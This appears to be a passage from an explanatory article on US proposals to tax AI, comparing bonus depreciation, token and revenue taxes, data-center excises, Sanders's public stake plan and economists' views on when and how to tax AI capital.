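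The figures differ partly because many shareholders don't pay the second tax. Pension funds, retirement accounts and universities own a large share of American stock and mostly owe nothing on dividends or gains. A wealthy person can also hold shares until death, when the income tax on the gain disappears.

The other reason is bonus depreciation. Michel treats it as a matter of timing, because the government still gets 21 percent of what the servers eventually earn. Acemoglu and colleagues measure how much tax raises the return a machine must earn to be worth buying. With an immediate deduction, the corporate tax barely raises that return, as the $1 million example shows. Their measure is more useful for judging whether a firm will replace a clerk, though Michel's figures are more useful for judging how heavily the government taxes an AI fortune.

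Suppose a clerk will do a job for $50,000 a year in take-home pay and a machine can do it for $60,000. If taxes take 28 percent of labor costs and 5 percent of machine costs, the clerk costs the employer about $69,000 and the machine about $63,000. Warren is right that taxes can lead the employer to buy the machine even though the clerk would be cheaper without them.

But correcting the imbalance doesn't require a tax on machines. Michel would cut income and payroll taxes, which would make the clerk cheaper to employ without changing the price of computing. He would pay for this with spending cuts, which Warren would reject. She could instead use the wealth tax, which Saez and Zucman expect to raise $514 billion. That could replace almost 30 percent of payroll taxes, which raise about $1.75 trillion a year, but she would have to give up the programs she wants the wealth tax to fund.

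### What bonus depreciation is worth

According to Warren (2025), in *Letter to Joint Committee on Taxation on Bonus Depreciation*, Congress introduced the full immediate write-off in 2010 as a temporary measure, and making it permanent in 2025 will cost $362.7 billion over ten years. Almazora writes that when Warren and two colleagues wrote to four technology companies about their AI deductions this September, they also asked about lobbying before the law passed and cited a report that corporate tax payments were down 25 percent this year.

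A large deduction in one year can make the tax benefit look bigger than it is. Deducting $1 million of servers at once saves a company $210,000 in tax. Spreading the deductions over five years would save tax worth about $184,000 today at a 7 percent interest rate, so the immediate deduction is worth only about $26,000 more, or 2.6 percent of the price. For the $30 billion of hardware in a gigawatt data center, the difference is about $770 million.

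Spread over five years, this is $154 million a year, as much as the site would pay under an energy excise of almost 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ending bonus depreciation would therefore tax infrastructure about as heavily as that excise. Michel would keep the write-off for every industry but repeal subsidies he considers real handouts, such as state property-tax abatements and federal energy credits for projects that power data centers.

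### The proposals that followed

| Sponsor | What the tax falls on | Rate | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Value of tokens sold or AI revenue | 2% or 3% to start | House bill introduced August 6 |
| Sen. Mark Warner | AI data centers, through the loss of bonus depreciation | Existing corporate rate | Senate bill introduced July 21 |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data-center operators' revenue, plus the loss of several tax breaks | Low single digits | Draft text released October 23 |
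| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Ownership of large AI companies | 50%, once, in shares | Senate proposal |

None of these is law, and neither is Warren's wealth tax. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, when this Congress ends, will expire. Republicans are mostly opposed, though Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad".

#### Casar's tax on AI sales

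Casar would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the rates would be 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is now before two committees.

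At the starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), companies would also owe the tax if they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to cut workforce costs. That rule would close one loophole but require the IRS to decide why a company installed its software.

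City Journal's objection fits this tax better than it fits Warren's. A 3 percent tax on sales falls directly on use, and it is about three times as heavy as a one-cent energy excise, which adds about 1 percent to the cost of computing. If customers paid all of it, demand estimates from the token market suggest that they would use about 3 percent less. Casar agrees with City Journal that the tax would slow adoption, but in his op-ed for The American Prospect he called slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adjust.

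The link to unemployment is a bigger weakness. A tax like this would have risen sharply in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed unemployment to 14.8 percent, even though AI had nothing to do with the job losses. Casar could reply that the jobs program would be most useful in a recession, whatever caused it.

Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from using models, against his own financial interest. Taxing a percentage of revenue is much safer than charging a fixed amount per token. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, but some models cost 7 cents per million tokens in 2024, so the fraction would have to be closer to a millionth of a cent.

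#### Warner's limit on write-offs

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would deny bonus depreciation to data centers that use at least 20 percent of their space or capacity for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) does not specify how to measure the 20 percent. It exempts buildings certified Gold or Platinum under LEED, a green-building rating system. It also requires large data centers to disclose their water and electricity use.

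The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, estimates that the plan would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after accounting for taxes lost because the economy would be smaller. It estimates that the plan would reduce the economy's long-run size by less than 0.05 percent (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*).

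These totals make the plan look more lucrative than it is. About $26 billion of the $29.9 billion would arrive in the first four years, and from 2034 the plan would lose money because companies would be taking deductions for servers that they would otherwise have already deducted in full. In 2036, the smaller economy would cost the Treasury an extra $2 billion. If the government collects about 18 cents of each dollar of income, that means national income would be about $11 billion lower that year. This is a tiny share of the economy, but it is hard to justify when the plan would no longer be raising money.

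Lautz and colleagues assume that half of data centers would exceed the 20 percent threshold and that a tenth would escape through LEED certification. They say the ten-year figure could range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion under different assumptions. But all three scenarios imply the same initial data-center investment, about $144 billion in 2027. The article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few big AI companies will make $581 billion in capital investments in 2026. Much of that will go abroad or into things other than equipment, but if even half went to eligible American equipment, both the revenue and the economic loss would be about twice as large.

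The green-building exemption could push revenue far below the range. Keeping the write-off is worth about $770 million for a gigawatt data center, so a developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on certification and still save money. Warner might be pleased with that result, but his plan would then encourage efficient buildings and raise little money. City Journal's objection applies in principle to his plan, though the Tax Foundation's own estimate suggests the effect on the economy would be very small.

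#### Wyden's tax on data-center revenue

Wyden would take away bonus depreciation from new data centers too, along with tax benefits for real-estate trusts and for investment in poor areas. He would add an excise on operators' gross receipts, which are everything they take in before costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) gives neither an exact rate nor a revenue estimate.

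Some companies use their own data centers and so have no sales to tax. For operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets, the government would therefore estimate minimum receipts by adding a profit margin to costs such as equipment, wages and electricity. The paper also covers data centers in space, but leaves open what to do about foreign ones that serve American customers.

If a gigawatt data center took in $10 billion a year, a 3 percent tax would cost it $300 million, or about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wyden's plan therefore taxes infrastructure more heavily than Virginia's or Salinas's, even before the loss of bonus depreciation. It also mostly spares equipment installed before 2024, except for the largest companies. That seems fair to owners who built under the old rules, but taxing existing equipment would discourage much less construction than taxing new equipment.

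In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates*, Michel (2026) warns of total tax rates above 100 percent. He models a $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit. A 3 percent tax on revenue would be $6.6 million, or 20 percent of profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where the model data center already pays 80 percent of its profit in taxes, no profit would be left. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total rate would rise from 24 to 44 percent.

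These figures assume that the operator can't pass any of the tax on to customers. If it raised its prices by about 3 percent and kept its customers, its profit would hardly change. The tax could wipe out some operators' profits or make AI more expensive, but a dollar of tax passed on to customers doesn't also come out of profit. Michel is right that taxing revenue hits weak businesses harder than strong ones, which is a strange result for a tax aimed at trillion-dollar companies.

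Wyden has since turned the paper into draft legislation and would use the excise to help workers. A companion bill would expand unemployment insurance and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI. Warren cosponsors that bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

#### Public stakes in AI companies

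Sanders would take a 50% stake in each of the biggest AI companies, paid in shares, and put it in a national fund. His one-time tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts, Almazora reports. Half of Anthropic at its January value of $350 billion would be worth $175 billion, about as much as a one-cent energy excise would raise in a century.

The idea has support outside the left. President Trump has proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund. The Washington Examiner's *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* (2026) attacks both his proposal and Sanders's plan. Osmonbekov reports that Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. A guest on the Tax Notes podcast argued that even a minority stake would give the public a voice in the companies' decisions.

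Taking existing shares doesn't make electricity or servers cost more, and the companies don't have to sell anything to pay. Of all the AI-specific taxes, this one deals most directly with Warren's complaint about who owns the industry. But it could discourage future investment. If investors in the next important technology expected a 10 percent chance of losing half their shares, they would value those shares about 5 percent lower and finance fewer companies. The government would also own a large part of an industry it regulates, and might hesitate to impose a safety rule that lowered the value of its shares.

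### What is the tax for?

The Tax Foundation thinks Congress should leave AI to the ordinary tax system. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, favor simple rules, low rates and broad bases, and expect existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains to capture much of AI's success. They also doubt that the government can identify who lost a job to AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers hurt by imports, reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it was hard to prove that trade caused a layoff. Instead, they would improve unemployment insurance for everyone, which is also part of Wyden's proposal.

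City Journal's confidence in existing taxes is only partly justified. Owners of AI fortunes pay capital gains tax only when they sell their assets, and many never sell. But fears that AI will shrink government revenue look exaggerated. ITIF calculates that labor's share of income, about 57 percent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modeled several AI scenarios and found that the federal budget improved in all of them.

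In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel use that research to argue for prioritizing stronger taxes on all income from capital, such as higher corporate and capital gains rates, over a special tax on AI. Forecasters expect federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056, and even the best AI scenario leaves it near 126 percent. Debt falls most when AI moves income from workers to owners. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below its current share of GDP.

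They also ask lawmakers to decide what an AI tax should accomplish. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI down much. Casar wants to slow AI and raise money, but Warren wants only the money, so she should prefer taxes that change behavior as little as possible. By that standard, the energy excise is one of the weaker parts of her plan.

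Ramzanali's catalog lists 34 options Warren could choose from. Ten are taxes on data centers and two are taxes on chips or computer equipment, so City Journal's objection to taxing infrastructure applies directly to about a third of the list. Another ten fall on AI companies and products, and some of these, such as token taxes, would raise the price of using AI. Ramzanali doesn't rank the options, because he thinks taxes can also limit corporate power or make data centers pay for local harm. A tax that is a poor source of revenue might still serve one of those purposes.

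Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The Future of Tax Policy*, argue that the right tax depends on how far AI has advanced. While AI is only beginning to replace workers, they favor taxing consumption and leaving computing and robots untaxed. Michel also wants to tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. A consumption tax would protect infrastructure completely but collect very little from people who spend a small part of their wealth. If the founder with $10 billion spent $50 million a year, a 20 percent consumption tax would collect $10 million, compared with $289 million from Warren's wealth tax.

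The academic version of their work looks further ahead, to machines that can do almost all valuable work. Korinek, in *Public finance in the age of AI*, written with Lockwood, considers a stage in which AI systems also use a growing share of the economy's resources for themselves. Taxes on human spending would then miss much of the economy, and the government might have to tax the AI systems directly. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, which had no role in the paper.)

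They compare such a tax to a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. If AI capital grew by 10 percent a year, $100 left untaxed would become $259 in ten years. A society that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would value that at about $159 today, so it should wait to tax. Once growth slowed to 3 percent, the same $100 would become $134 in ten years, worth only about $82 today, so the society should tax now. City Journal would need a rule like this to decide when to shift from maximizing the gains to distributing them.
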